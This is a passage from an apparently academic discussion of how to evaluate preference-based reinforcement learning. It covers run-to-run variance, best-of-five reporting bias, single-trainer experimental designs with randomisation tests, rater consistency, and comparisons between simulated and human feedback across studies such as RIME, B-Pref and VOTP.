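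*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured a similar effect. The researchers trained ten scoring layers on the same comparisons and measured how much their scores for the same response differed. The variance ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7. Even the low end is a large spread, since a gap of 1.7 between two outputs means an 85% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. Part of the variance could be a constant offset between layers, which is harmless because only differences between scores affect choices. However, all ten layers sat on the same frozen language model, which removes one source of real disagreement.

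### What three or five runs can show

Let s be the standard deviation of the results across an experiment's runs. The 95% t-interval for the average result has a half-width of t × s/√n, where n is the number of runs. The multiplier t is larger when n is small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For five runs, t is 2.78, so the half-width is about 1.2s.

A comparison between one new run and an average of earlier runs needs a larger margin, t × s × √(1 + 1/n), because the new run also varies by chance.

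| Runs | Half-width of 95% interval for the average | Gap at which one new run stands out (5% level) | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5s | 5.0s | 0.5s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 1.2s | 3.0s | 0.6s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 0.7s | 2.4s | 0.7s to 1.8s |

The last column shows why three runs are such weak evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that their standard deviation of 4.4 points was compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. All of these figures assume that results follow a bell curve. But two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like the results of a procedure that usually works and sometimes fails, in which case the intervals are only a rough guide.

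For the accuracy objective in *Why2Speak*, the formula gives an interval from about −0.20 to +0.26, so the three runs together don't establish whether the effect is positive or negative, although each is significant on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2017 claim that human feedback beat simulated feedback on the Ant robot. The simulated-user curve averaged five runs, so the single human run had to differ from it by about 3.0s to be statistically significant at the 5% level, where s is the standard deviation between runs. The averaged curve alone doesn't show whether it did, because s can't be calculated from it.

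Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, and their standard errors give a rough estimate of s: about 16% of the average score on Half-Cheetah and 19% on Hopper. If Ant was similar, the human run needed to score roughly 50% to 60% above the simulated-user average. The margin needed was probably larger, because Henderson and colleagues' robots learned from the built-in score, and Christiano and colleagues found training on learned scores more variable. The formula also assumes that runs with people vary no more than runs with a simulated user, which is doubtful because people, unlike a simulated user, can get tired or change their minds.

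Ant also attracted attention because it was the most favourable of eight robot comparisons. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level is about one in three. Correcting for this raises the gap needed for significance from 3.0s to about 5.8s. On the driving game Enduro, the comparison curve averaged only three runs, so the gap had to be 5.0s even without a correction.

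Confirming a small improvement takes many runs of both methods. Verma assumes a standard deviation of 5 points and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces that number to a ninth, so a training procedure that varies less between runs can help more than additional runs.

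Results from a single seed can support some claims. Verma accepts them for quantities whose variation is visible within one run, such as training speed or an average over many prompts. He rejects them for small gains in accuracy and for any claim that a method is stable, and he retracted his own single-seed claim that a compressed model performed as well as the full version. A single run can also support a large effect if someone has measured the spread between runs of nearly the same procedure. The gain from reinforcement learning in *OpenThoughts-Agent* was about 5 points, while the averages over its groups of tests varied by 1.6 to 2.0 points between runs. Few preference-learning experiments with real people can rely on such a measurement.

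### The best of five

Researchers who do repeat their runs sometimes report only the best one. For normally distributed results, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the best run therefore inflates every score, especially for erratic methods. Suppose two methods both average 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their best-of-five scores will average about 11.2 and 13.5, and a reader will think the erratic method is much better.

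Yu and colleagues used this rule for the robots that volunteers steered by picking the best and worst videos. Because they also published standard deviations, readers can estimate the averages by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from each score.

| Task | Best of five: no feedback → volunteers | Estimated average: no feedback → volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 → −0.018 | −0.41 → −0.36 |
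| Ant | 9.35 → 11.14 | 6.6 → 10.7 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 → 8.39 | 6.4 → 7.8 |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 → 10.74 | 6.6 → 9.7 |
| AllegroHand | 23.9 → 24.1 | 14.7 → 16.6 |

Surprisingly, the correction makes the volunteers' feedback look more beneficial. Results without feedback varied more between runs on every task, so the rule had made them look better than they were. With the correction, the estimated gain from feedback on Ant more than doubles. Human feedback seems to have prevented bad outcomes more than it improved the best ones.

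These estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve, are rough. The quadcopter's are hardly usable, because its scores can't exceed zero and vary too much to fit that curve. But whatever the distribution, the average of any five results is between 0.45s and 1.79s below the best of them. The volunteers' average must therefore have been at least 2.2 points above the average without feedback on Ant, and at least 0.7 points above it on ShadowHand. On the remaining tasks, the possible ranges of the two averages overlap.

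Each robot's score was also the highest it reached at any check during training, and each experiment without feedback counted only the best of its 30 robots. Using these maxima is fair if the user can recognise the best robot and keep it. For a new task with no built-in score, the user would have to judge by eye which robot is best.

Selecting the best result remains common. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, lists the top model across settings and seeds for each combination of starting model and training data. In its reinforcement learning experiments with 17 reward models, it reports the best intermediate version across various settings. The best of these systems outscored a comparable released model, which scored 60.3, but some of that advantage may come from having many attempts. The researchers advise readers to copy the recipe behind a good reward model instead of simply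 using the model. A reader who does so starts a new training run and should expect a result closer to the average than to the best.

### Reporting repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to print the result of every run. With three or five runs this takes one line, and readers can see a collapsed run that an average would hide. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares targeted with random selection of queries for language models, reports the mean, the variance and the seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* also separates the seed used to develop the method from the three run afterwards, so choices made to suit the development seed can't inflate the results from the other three.

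An average over training runs needs an interval, and "±" is ambiguous unless the paper defines it. Some papers use it for the standard deviation and others for the standard error, which for five runs is less than half as large, and neither gives a 95% interval.

Comparisons between two methods are much more precise when both use the same seeds and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) provides an example from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Across three seeds, the two methods had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points. Treating the runs as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the gain of about 1.0 to 3.4 points. But the gains within the pairs were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1, so nearly all the variation was common to both methods, and the paired interval is about 1.8 to 2.6. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses pairing in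 preference training by comparing each of five models before and after DPO. The improvement was much larger than its variation between seeds. Pairing will probably help less in an interactive loop, where the trainer's answers soon make the two runs diverge.

The bootstrap is another popular way to get an interval. The computer draws many new samples from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and records how much the average varies. This doesn't require the results to follow a bell curve, but it can only reuse the results it has. If s is the standard deviation across runs, a typical bootstrap interval for five runs has a half-width of about 0.8s, compared with 1.2s for the t-interval. For three runs, the half-widths are about 0.9s and 2.5s. With so few runs, the bootstrap can therefore make the average seem more certain than it is.

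The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one extreme run can't dominate. It works best when researchers pool many runs across many tasks. With a single user, it may discard failed runs that matter. If one run in three collapses, someone who plans to train a household robot only once will care a great deal about that risk.

Researchers should also decide in advance how long each run lasts and how many runs to do. A trainer who stops answering queries when the robot looks good has selected a lucky moment, as has someone who keeps the best saved version. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant has a similar effect. Testing accumulating data five times at equal intervals, each at the 5% level, produces a false positive about 14% of the time. Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their main experiments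 by fixing the number of comparisons for each kind of task.

None of these remedies adds a second trainer. A hundred runs with one trainer would narrow the interval for that trainer's average to about ±0.2s, but s would still measure only the variation between that trainer's runs.

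## Repeated experiments on the same person

Researchers can start each run with a new seed and an untrained robot, but they can't reset the trainer, who by the second session has practised, remembers what the last robot managed and may want something different. The intervals for repeated runs are calculated as if all of one trainer's runs came from the same distribution, so they don't account for these changes. If a trainer tries one method in the morning and another in the afternoon, the difference in results reflects both the methods and the change in the trainer.

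Psychologists and doctors have long run experiments on single individuals, and their designs deal with much of this problem.

### How the first session changes the second

Smith and Little note that people vary most when they begin a task, both from one attempt to the next and from one person to another, which is why vision scientists often use experienced observers. In preference learning, the second method a trainer tries may look better only because the trainer's answers have become more consistent with practice. Fatigue can make the second method look worse by making the answers less consistent, especially in sessions as long as the five hours each Atari game took in 2017.

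The trainer can also learn a way of answering in the first session and keep using it later. Experimenters call such lasting effects *carry-over*. In the delivery-game experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who had learned to count points in one game kept doing so in a different one. Trainers may pick up a similar habit from watching a robot respond to an hour of their answers, even if nobody intends it.

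Some trainers don't have a preference until being questioned leads them to form one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. For each of ten features, such as price or neckline, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so some may have been flimsy, but participants had felt unable to state one before getting help.

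Someone who has never watched a one-legged robot do a backflip is in a similar position. They may discover halfway through the first session that they care about a soft landing, and they will start the second session knowing it. The second session then shows how training goes with someone who already has a view, so it doesn't repeat the first. A new user would resemble the trainer at the start of the first session.

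### How often people repeat their own answers

The direct way to measure a trainer's consistency is to ask the same question again. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of individual preferences about robot behaviour, every participant answers questions about the same 20 scenarios twice. A difference in taste may explain why two people disagree, but it is a less likely explanation when one person gives two different answers to the same question.

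*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with pairs of chatbot answers. Ten participants compared the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This figure was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their reward models only on the strong preferences. However, with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

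If we ignore ties, mild preferences could explain the 68% agreement. Someone who chooses their favourite with probability p, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the preference is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.4. But participants would also have matched 68% of the time if they had been certain about 36% of the pairs and had chosen at random, with equal probability, on the rest. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't separate these explanations, because both predict three identical answers for 52% of pairs. A fourth showing would begin to separate them, because mild preferences would produce two votes for each side on about 15% of pairs, while the mixture of certainty and random choice would do so on 24%.

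The distinction matters because a reward model can learn from a weak preference but not from a random choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers in preference datasets express no preference. They accept that someone who chooses A three times in four has a weak preference worth training on. They are concerned about people who answer only because the task requires it, and about answers that change with the wording of the question. In one dataset, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored out of 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These were ratings of single answers, which may be less stable than choices between two answers.

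The noise also doesn't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a directional bias. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Other kinds of judgement can be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a delay with the texts in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and were within one point of their first rating in the other 8. Reversing the order is useful because a person who always picks the text on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

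Consistency figures also need to be compared with chance. In *PriorProof* (2026), raters compared the novelty of mathematical proofs and saw each of 12 pairs three times. A person choosing at random would, on average, give the same answer all three times for three of the 12 pairs. Three raters did so for 9 to 11 pairs. A fourth, who had spent about seven seconds on material meant to take at least 90 seconds, did so for four. The researchers excluded this rater, but they chose the consistency test only after seeing the results.

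Even a perfect consistency score has limited meaning, because people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to appear consistent, or misread the question the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

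A couple of repeats also can't separate random inconsistency from a gradual change of mind. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. Over ten sessions, researchers can see whether a person keeps switching, probably because they are unsure, or switches once and stays there, probably because they have changed their mind.

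### Arranging the sessions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether method A or method B trains better backflips for one person, who has time for eight sessions, and that practice alone improves the result by one point per session. If the person does four sessions with A and then four with B, B will appear four points better even if the methods are equally good. Alternating the methods (ABABABAB) reduces this false advantage to one point. The order ABBAABBA removes it entirely, but only if practice helps by the same amount each time, and people tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later.

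Randomising the order of the methods requires no assumption about the shape of the learning curve. A particular order may still favour one method, but the researcher knows how likely each order was and can account for this in the analysis. The researcher has to draw the order before the first session, because someone who chooses the next method after seeing how the last session went could give their preferred method the trainer's best days.

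Some conditions are easy to reverse. If a trainer's answers change when the screen displays numbers, the researcher can remove the numbers to see whether the answers change back, then display them again. Each time the answers change with the display, coincidence becomes a worse explanation, since an unrelated change in the trainer would have to happen at the right moment several times. Reversal doesn't work for anything the trainer learns permanently. A person who has learned what a good flip looks like will still know it when the researcher goes back to the first method.

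The researcher can leave a gap between sessions for temporary effects to fade. Doctors comparing treatments on a single patient call this a *washout* period, which gives one drug time to leave the body before the next one starts. A night's sleep removes fatigue and a week may weaken the memory of particular clips, but no practical gap will remove a skill or a newly formed preference. It is often best to let these settle over a few practice sessions that don't count, and then limit the conclusion to practised trainers.

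Neither the trainer nor anyone who scores the results should know which method is running. This is harder to ensure if one of them designed a method, because they may recognise its typical mistakes.

### Seventy ways to arrange eight sessions

A randomisation test uses the random order of the sessions to calculate a p-value. Suppose the researcher randomly assigns four of the eight sessions to method A and the other four to method B, which can be done in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways. Each session starts with an untrained robot and a new seed, and afterwards the trained robot attempts 20 flips. The scores below are invented.

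| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Clean landings | 9 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 17 |

Method A's sessions total 60 landings and method B's total 42. To test whether this difference could be luck, the researcher assumes that the choice of method had no effect. Session 5 would then have produced 16 landings under either method, and every other session's score would also have been the same. Only the labels A and B would depend on the draw.

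The researcher can now work out A's total for each of the 70 draws and count how many reach 60. The four highest scores are 17, 16, 14 and 13, which add up to 60, so only the actual draw reaches it. The one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. If the researcher would have been equally interested in a result favoring B, the opposite draw counts too and the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

A small change in the results would double both p-values. If session 2 had produced 12 landings and session 6 had produced 13, A's total would be 59. Two draws reach that total, so the one-sided p-value would be 0.029 and the two-sided p-value would be 0.057.

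The test is valid even though the scores in the table rise over time. It holds the eight scores fixed, including any effects of practice, fatigue and mood, and compares the actual draw with other possible draws. It doesn't require independent sessions or scores that follow a bell curve.

A randomization test needs enough possible session orders to produce a small p-value. With eight sessions split equally between two methods, there are 70 orders, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/70, however large the difference between the methods. The limit is 1/20 with six sessions and 1/6 with four. Restricting the random draw raises the limit, because the analysis must use only the orders that the draw allowed. For example, if a researcher avoids long blocks by forbidding three sessions in a row with the same method, the eight sessions have 34 possible orders and the smallest p-value is 0.029.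 If each successive pair of sessions must include both methods, only 16 orders remain and the smallest p-value is 0.0625.

Eight sessions are also too few to detect most modest differences. The methods must differ by about two standard deviations of the session scores to give an 80% chance of a significant one-sided result. This figure comes from the usual calculation for a t-test, which should be close enough here.

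Carry-over makes a positive result harder to interpret. If A produces excellent flips, the trainer may judge the next robot by a higher standard, and a session with B would then go differently because it followed A. A small p-value would still be evidence that the choice of method affected something. But the difference of 4.5 landings per session would no longer estimate how many more landings a trainer who only used A would get than one who only used B.

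### Two algorithms and one blind labeller

A researcher can also run two methods at once instead of alternating between them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used this design to compare its training algorithm, also called RIME, with an earlier one, PEBBLE. Five students with no background in robotics taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The researchers told them only the goal.

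For each student, the researchers started both training programs at the same time. Each time the programs paused for answers, the researchers shuffled together the pairs of clips from both. The student chose the better clip in each pair without knowing which algorithm had produced it, and the software returned each answer to the right program. Both programs then resumed training. The researchers never pooled answers from different students. Training used 100 answers, ten at a time, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip. Labelling took about five minutes, but the session lasted about 20 because the student had to wait for the programs.

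This controls for practice, fatigue and mood, because they affect both algorithms equally at every stage. The students also could not have favoured RIME unless they could recognise its clips and knew which algorithm the researchers hoped would win.

Cheng and colleagues present the results as learning curves and report that RIME significantly outperformed PEBBLE, producing robots that could do several flips in a row. They also found that nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong. Random answers would have been wrong half the time, so the students' answers were a very poor signal to learn from.

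RIME handles such answers by ignoring any to which the reward model assigned too low a probability, using a threshold that tightens during training. If the probability was below one in a thousand, RIME instead reverses the answer and trains on the opposite choice. Before the first answers arrive, RIME also trains the reward model to reward unfamiliar poses, so that learning from the answers doesn't start from scratch.

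The researchers counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with a hand-written formula for backflips, which they credit to Christiano and colleagues. This is probably the formula that produced less elegant backflips than human feedback did in 2017, so some of the 40% may have reflected taste rather than mistakes. Repeated queries would have helped, since a student who gives the same "wrong" answer twice probably means it. The learning curves probably use the same formula as their measure. If so, they show that RIME came closer to the experts' formula, but not necessarily to what each student wanted. An algorithm that overrules surprising answers could do well on that measure and still serve a trainer with unusual tastes badly.

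The shuffled design also allows carry-over. A student who sees a good flip from one algorithm learns what a good flip looks like and may use this when answering questions about the other. The comparison therefore applies to trainers who watch both algorithms, while an ordinary user would see only one.

Each student seems to have trained one robot with each algorithm, so the difference for any one student could be due to a lucky seed. To show that RIME works better for a particular student, the researchers would have to repeat the paired session with new seeds. The five students provide five separate comparisons. If the algorithms were equally good, RIME would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, but the researchers published only the overall result, not how many comparisons RIME won.

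### Tuning a hearing aid

Some devices need to suit only one user. A hearing aid has many interacting settings, and the standard formula audiologists use to compensate for hearing loss doesn't account for personal taste. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) proposes software that lets users tune their own devices by comparing two configurations at a time. The preferred configuration is then compared with a new one.

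They assume that each user has one favourite combination of settings and likes others less the further they are from it. For a single control that runs from 0 to 1, the value of a setting x is

v(x) = −√λ × |x − θ|,

where θ is the favourite position and λ measures the user's sensitivity. If the favourite is 0.6 and λ is 100, a setting of 0.5 has a value of −1 and a setting of 0.8 has a value of −2. The software adds random error to both values, with a standard deviation of 1, and predicts that the user will pick the higher total. Here the user should choose 0.5 about 76% of the time. After each answer, the software updates its estimates of θ and λ and picks the next comparison to reduce its uncertainty about the user's future answers.

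Ignatenko and colleagues tested this only on simulated users, whose favourite was fixed by design. They note that people often don't know their own preferences. A real user's favourite might also change as they get used to a sound. The surviving setting becomes more familiar with each comparison, which could help it win the next one.

A single-person trial could test whether the tuning was worthwhile. Each week the device would use either the new setting or the audiologist's original, in random order and without the user knowing which. The user would rate their hearing every evening, and the analysis would leave out the first days of each week as a washout. Hearing aids suit this design better than robot training does, because the device can return exactly to its old setting. After eight weeks, the randomisation test would work as before, with weeks in place of sessions. A clear result would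 give this user a good reason to keep the new setting, whatever other users prefer.

### From one person to others

A well-designed experiment of this kind can show that a method caused a better result for the person who took part. Some psychologists think their field should rely on such experiments much more. Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, calls the reliance on comparisons between groups arguably the most fundamental problem in psychology. Smith and Little make the statistical case with a simulation that varied how many of four participants had an effect. Each participant completed 400 trials in each of four conditions. Tests on individuals detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. The usual analysis of group averages detected it nearly 100% of the time when all four participants had it, but only about 30% of the time if even one did not.

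*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes, takes the opposing view. It argues that small studies usually miss real effects and often exaggerate the ones they find, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in a small sample. The two sides are partly discussing different quantities, since 1,600 trials are plenty to establish what happens in one person even though four people may be far too few to estimate a population average.

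Preference learning rarely provides that much data about one person. A trainer can answer hundreds of queries, which may be enough to measure with the precision Smith and Little have in mind whether different wording changes this person's choices on a fixed list of clips. But in a comparison of training methods, each run gives only one data point, and a patient volunteer might complete eight runs. Smith and Little recommend larger samples where researchers can collect only limited data from each person, where observation changes what they want to measure, or where they want to estimate a quantity for a population. Training a robot from preferences often meets the first two conditions, and any claim about users in general meets the third.

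Researchers can test whether a single-user result holds for other people by repeating the experiment with them. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes this practice in research on animal minds, where each animal is a complete experiment and adding another animal repeats it. The five students in the RIME study fit this pattern, although each provided only one comparison. How far a few successes generalize to a population depends on how the researchers chose the participants and how many replications failed.

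A researcher can also generalize from one person by arguing that other people share the cause of the result. Ebbinghaus could study forgetting in himself because other people's memories work in much the same way. The same argument applies to some results in preference learning. If RIME helps one trainer because it filters out careless clicks, it should help other trainers who click carelessly, and a researcher can check whether they do by repeating a few queries. The argument does not apply to the preferences themselves, however consistently one trainer expresses them.

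## Experiments with simulated users

A simulated user starts every run in exactly the same state, without the practice, fatigue and new opinions that a human trainer carries from one session into the next. Researchers can therefore repeat a run as often as they have computing time for.

Simulated users also answer instantly. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a new training method with the older PEBBLE on eight simulated robot tasks, running each method ten times per task. Each run used 500 to 10,000 queries, depending on the task, for a total of about 1.66 million. To answer them all at four seconds each, a typical pace for the contractors of 2017, a person would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. The paper's experiment with human volunteers used one task and 400 queries per run.

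The researcher also has an exact formula for what a simulated user prefers, which nobody has for a person, and can use it to measure how well the finished system satisfies that preference.

These advantages have made simulation the default. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work on preference-based training from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

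### Answers from a known score

The simplest simulated user adds up the task's built-in score over each clip and always picks the clip with the higher total. A program like this produced the 2017 comparison curves and made the picks in the first test of ICPL. This is a useful check because a method should at least be able to recover a known preference from perfect answers.

Cao and colleagues' method starts from a rough score, such as a formula that rewards moving the robot's hand towards an object, and uses preferences to learn a correction. As a harder test, they reversed the sign of the rough score so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The method still reached a 100% success rate, but on a door-unlocking task it learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which does not use a rough score.

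People don't give perfect answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a set of imperfect answerers, each with a single flaw.

| Answerer | How it differs from the perfect one |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so close comparisons are nearly coin flips |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
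| Skipping | Discards the pair if both clips score below a threshold |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the two scores are close |

The short-sighted answerer gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps receive about 65% of the total weight, so the answerer will prefer a robot that stumbles early and recovers to one that walks well and then trips.

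Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm, with ten runs per condition. Both methods learned fairly well from answerers that skipped pairs or declared ties. On a four-legged robot, those answers were more useful than perfect ones. Both methods often did badly with the random and mistaken answerers.

The random answerer follows the same formula that the reward model assumes, so the model already accounts for its noise. The mistaken answerer breaks that assumption, because no set of scores explains why someone would sometimes prefer a robot that has fallen over. Each program has only one flaw, so researchers can see which flaw harms learning. A real trainer probably has several, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of the programs may exactly match human behaviour.

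### How much error a method tolerates

Simulation lets researchers vary the user's error rate and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible with people. Cao and colleagues did this on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The table shows the final success rate when the simulated user was wrong in 10% and 15% of cases.

| Method | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, no rough score | 16.0% | 2.3% |
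| Rough score written by hand | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Rough score written by a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Rough score learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Raising the error rate by five points roughly halved the success of the two best versions. A user of the method would want to know whether real trainers' error rates are closer to the lower or the higher value.

Repeated questions can help estimate how often people err. A user who errs independently 10% of the time gives the same answer twice in 82% of cases. The people who compared chatbot answers again after three days made the same choice in only 68% of cases, which corresponds to an error rate of up to 20%. They were judging different materials, but an assumed error rate of 10% could easily be too low.

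It may also be wrong to model users' errors as independent. If some of the students' "wrong" answers in the RIME study reflected a consistent taste, such as a preference for slower flips, those answers would have agreed with one another, and the robot would have learned much more from them than from random errors of the same frequency.

### Scripted answers compared with human ones

A few studies have trained the same method on both scripted and human answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOTP, a method that needs only ten answers per task. It guesses the answers for another 10,000 or 50,000 pairs of clips by measuring how similar the clips are to the ten labelled pairs. The scripted answers came from the built-in score. Four people without a background in robotics supplied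 the human answers for the robot-arm tasks, and those for the walking and hopping tasks came from an earlier dataset.

The table gives averages over five runs. Walking and hopping scores are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, and the other scores are success rates. The first column comes from a separate test in which the reward was always zero, so the robot could only imitate the recorded behaviour.

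| Task | Zero reward | Scripted answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert data | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, practice data | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half expert data | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

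On average, scripted answers seem to be a good substitute for human ones, which produced most of the same improvement over zero reward. But more than three-quarters of the total difference between the two comes from one task, the walker with half expert data, where human answers scored 17.3 points lower than scripted ones and about ten points lower than zero reward. Someone who relied on the simulation would have expected answers to help on this task, when human answers may have done harm.

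The 17-point drop is too large to be explained by the random seeds. A t-test on the five runs per condition gives a p-value of about 0.004, or 0.03 after correcting for the seven tasks. However, the human answers for this task came from a fixed dataset, so the runs show only how much the result varies when training is repeated, not how much it would vary with other people's answers. With only ten answers, one or two odd choices could have caused the drop.

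An eighth task, Hopper with practice data, had the opposite result. Luu and colleagues found that even large numbers of scripted answers didn't work for any of the methods they compared. When they used human answers instead, VOTP scored 91.1. This may be because a person can see that a robot is about to fall, whereas the program only counts the points scored before the clip ends. Failure with a simulated user therefore doesn't always predict failure with people.

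Kharyal and colleagues compared human and simulated feedback using ratings instead of pairwise choices. Eight people rated recorded clips of simulated robots. Seven rated clips of Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper. The researchers used each person's 100 ratings per task to train five reward models, then trained a robot on each model. Their method, R4, did only slightly worse on Reacher with human ratings than with simulated ones.

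The simulated and human ratings were much less alike. The simulated rater sorted clips into bands by their built-in score, and the researchers gave it an equal number of clips from each band. People chose their own scales and used 4 to 12 levels. Some gave a particular rating to only one clip, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in scores. R4 seems to tolerate these differences, perhaps because it uses only the order of the ratings.

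The instructions probably brought the human ratings closer to the simulated ones. For Reacher, participants learned that slow, controlled movements were better than fast ones, and that staying near the target was better than reaching it and leaving. For Hopper, the researchers ranked typical behaviours from falling immediately to several hops in a row. At least six of the eight participants also worked in artificial intelligence or machine learning. The small gap between human and simulated ratings shows that these participants could apply a standard they had been given. If they had judged by their own taste, their ratings might have differed more from the simulated ones and from one another.

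Of these comparisons, only the one by Cao and colleagues let people's answers influence later queries. Five volunteers trained a robot arm to open a window, and the new method learned faster than PEBBLE, as it had with simulated users. The researchers used this task only with people, so their results can't show how much worse the method learns from human answers than from scripted ones.

The screen also displayed each clip's built-in score, as a reference for difficult pairs. A volunteer could have copied the perfect answerer by choosing the larger number. But for one example pair in the paper, and others like it, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip. Cao and colleagues explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip overall. In the delivery-game experiments, displaying a number shifted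 people's choices towards it, so without the scores on screen the volunteers might have disagreed with the program more often.

The R4 and window-opening studies suggest that simulation can often identify the better of two methods. In both, the method that won with simulated users also won with people. But the researchers had designed the winning method in each case, and two successes are too few to establish how often the ranking would hold. The walker shows that simulation is a less reliable guide to how well a method will perform on a given task.

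### Borrowing the spread between runs

When each human trainer completes only one run, the results mix differences between people with differences between runs. Simulated users can help separate the two. Suppose five people train one robot each and their scores have a standard deviation of 12, while repeated runs with a simulated user have a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so the standard deviation between people would be about √(12² − 5²), or 10.9.

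Simulated runs can be used to estimate how much runs with people vary only if the two vary by the same amount. A simulated user that answers perfectly leaves out the trainer's inconsistency, so its runs may vary too little. In the VOTP results, the spread between runs was larger with human answers on five of the seven tasks, although this is weak evidence because there were only five runs per task. It would be better to use a simulated user that gives the same answer to a repeated question about as often as the trainers do.

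The 12 is a rough estimate because it comes from only five trainers. The simulation makes the run-to-run part more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty about people.

### Language models that play a profile

Many preferences about AI assistants have no built-in score. For example, an assistant may finish a task correctly and still annoy a user by asking too many questions. Researchers who study such preferences often write a profile of a user and have a language model play that person. The assistants in the following studies learn from corrections and other reactions in conversation, and they store what they learn in memory instead of a reward model. These studies still raise the question of whether findings about one user apply to others.

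In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules. They wrote three profiles, each listing preferences, the conditions under which they apply, and their exceptions. During a learning phase, the simulated user read the assistant's work and wrote a correction if it violated the profile. The researchers then froze the assistant's memory and counted violations on new tasks, without further corrections.

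TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six combinations of three language models and two sets of tasks. In one combination, it violated 34.7% of the applicable preferences, compared with 73.6% for PGMem, the strongest competing system. The smallest gap was between 12.6% and 15.6%.

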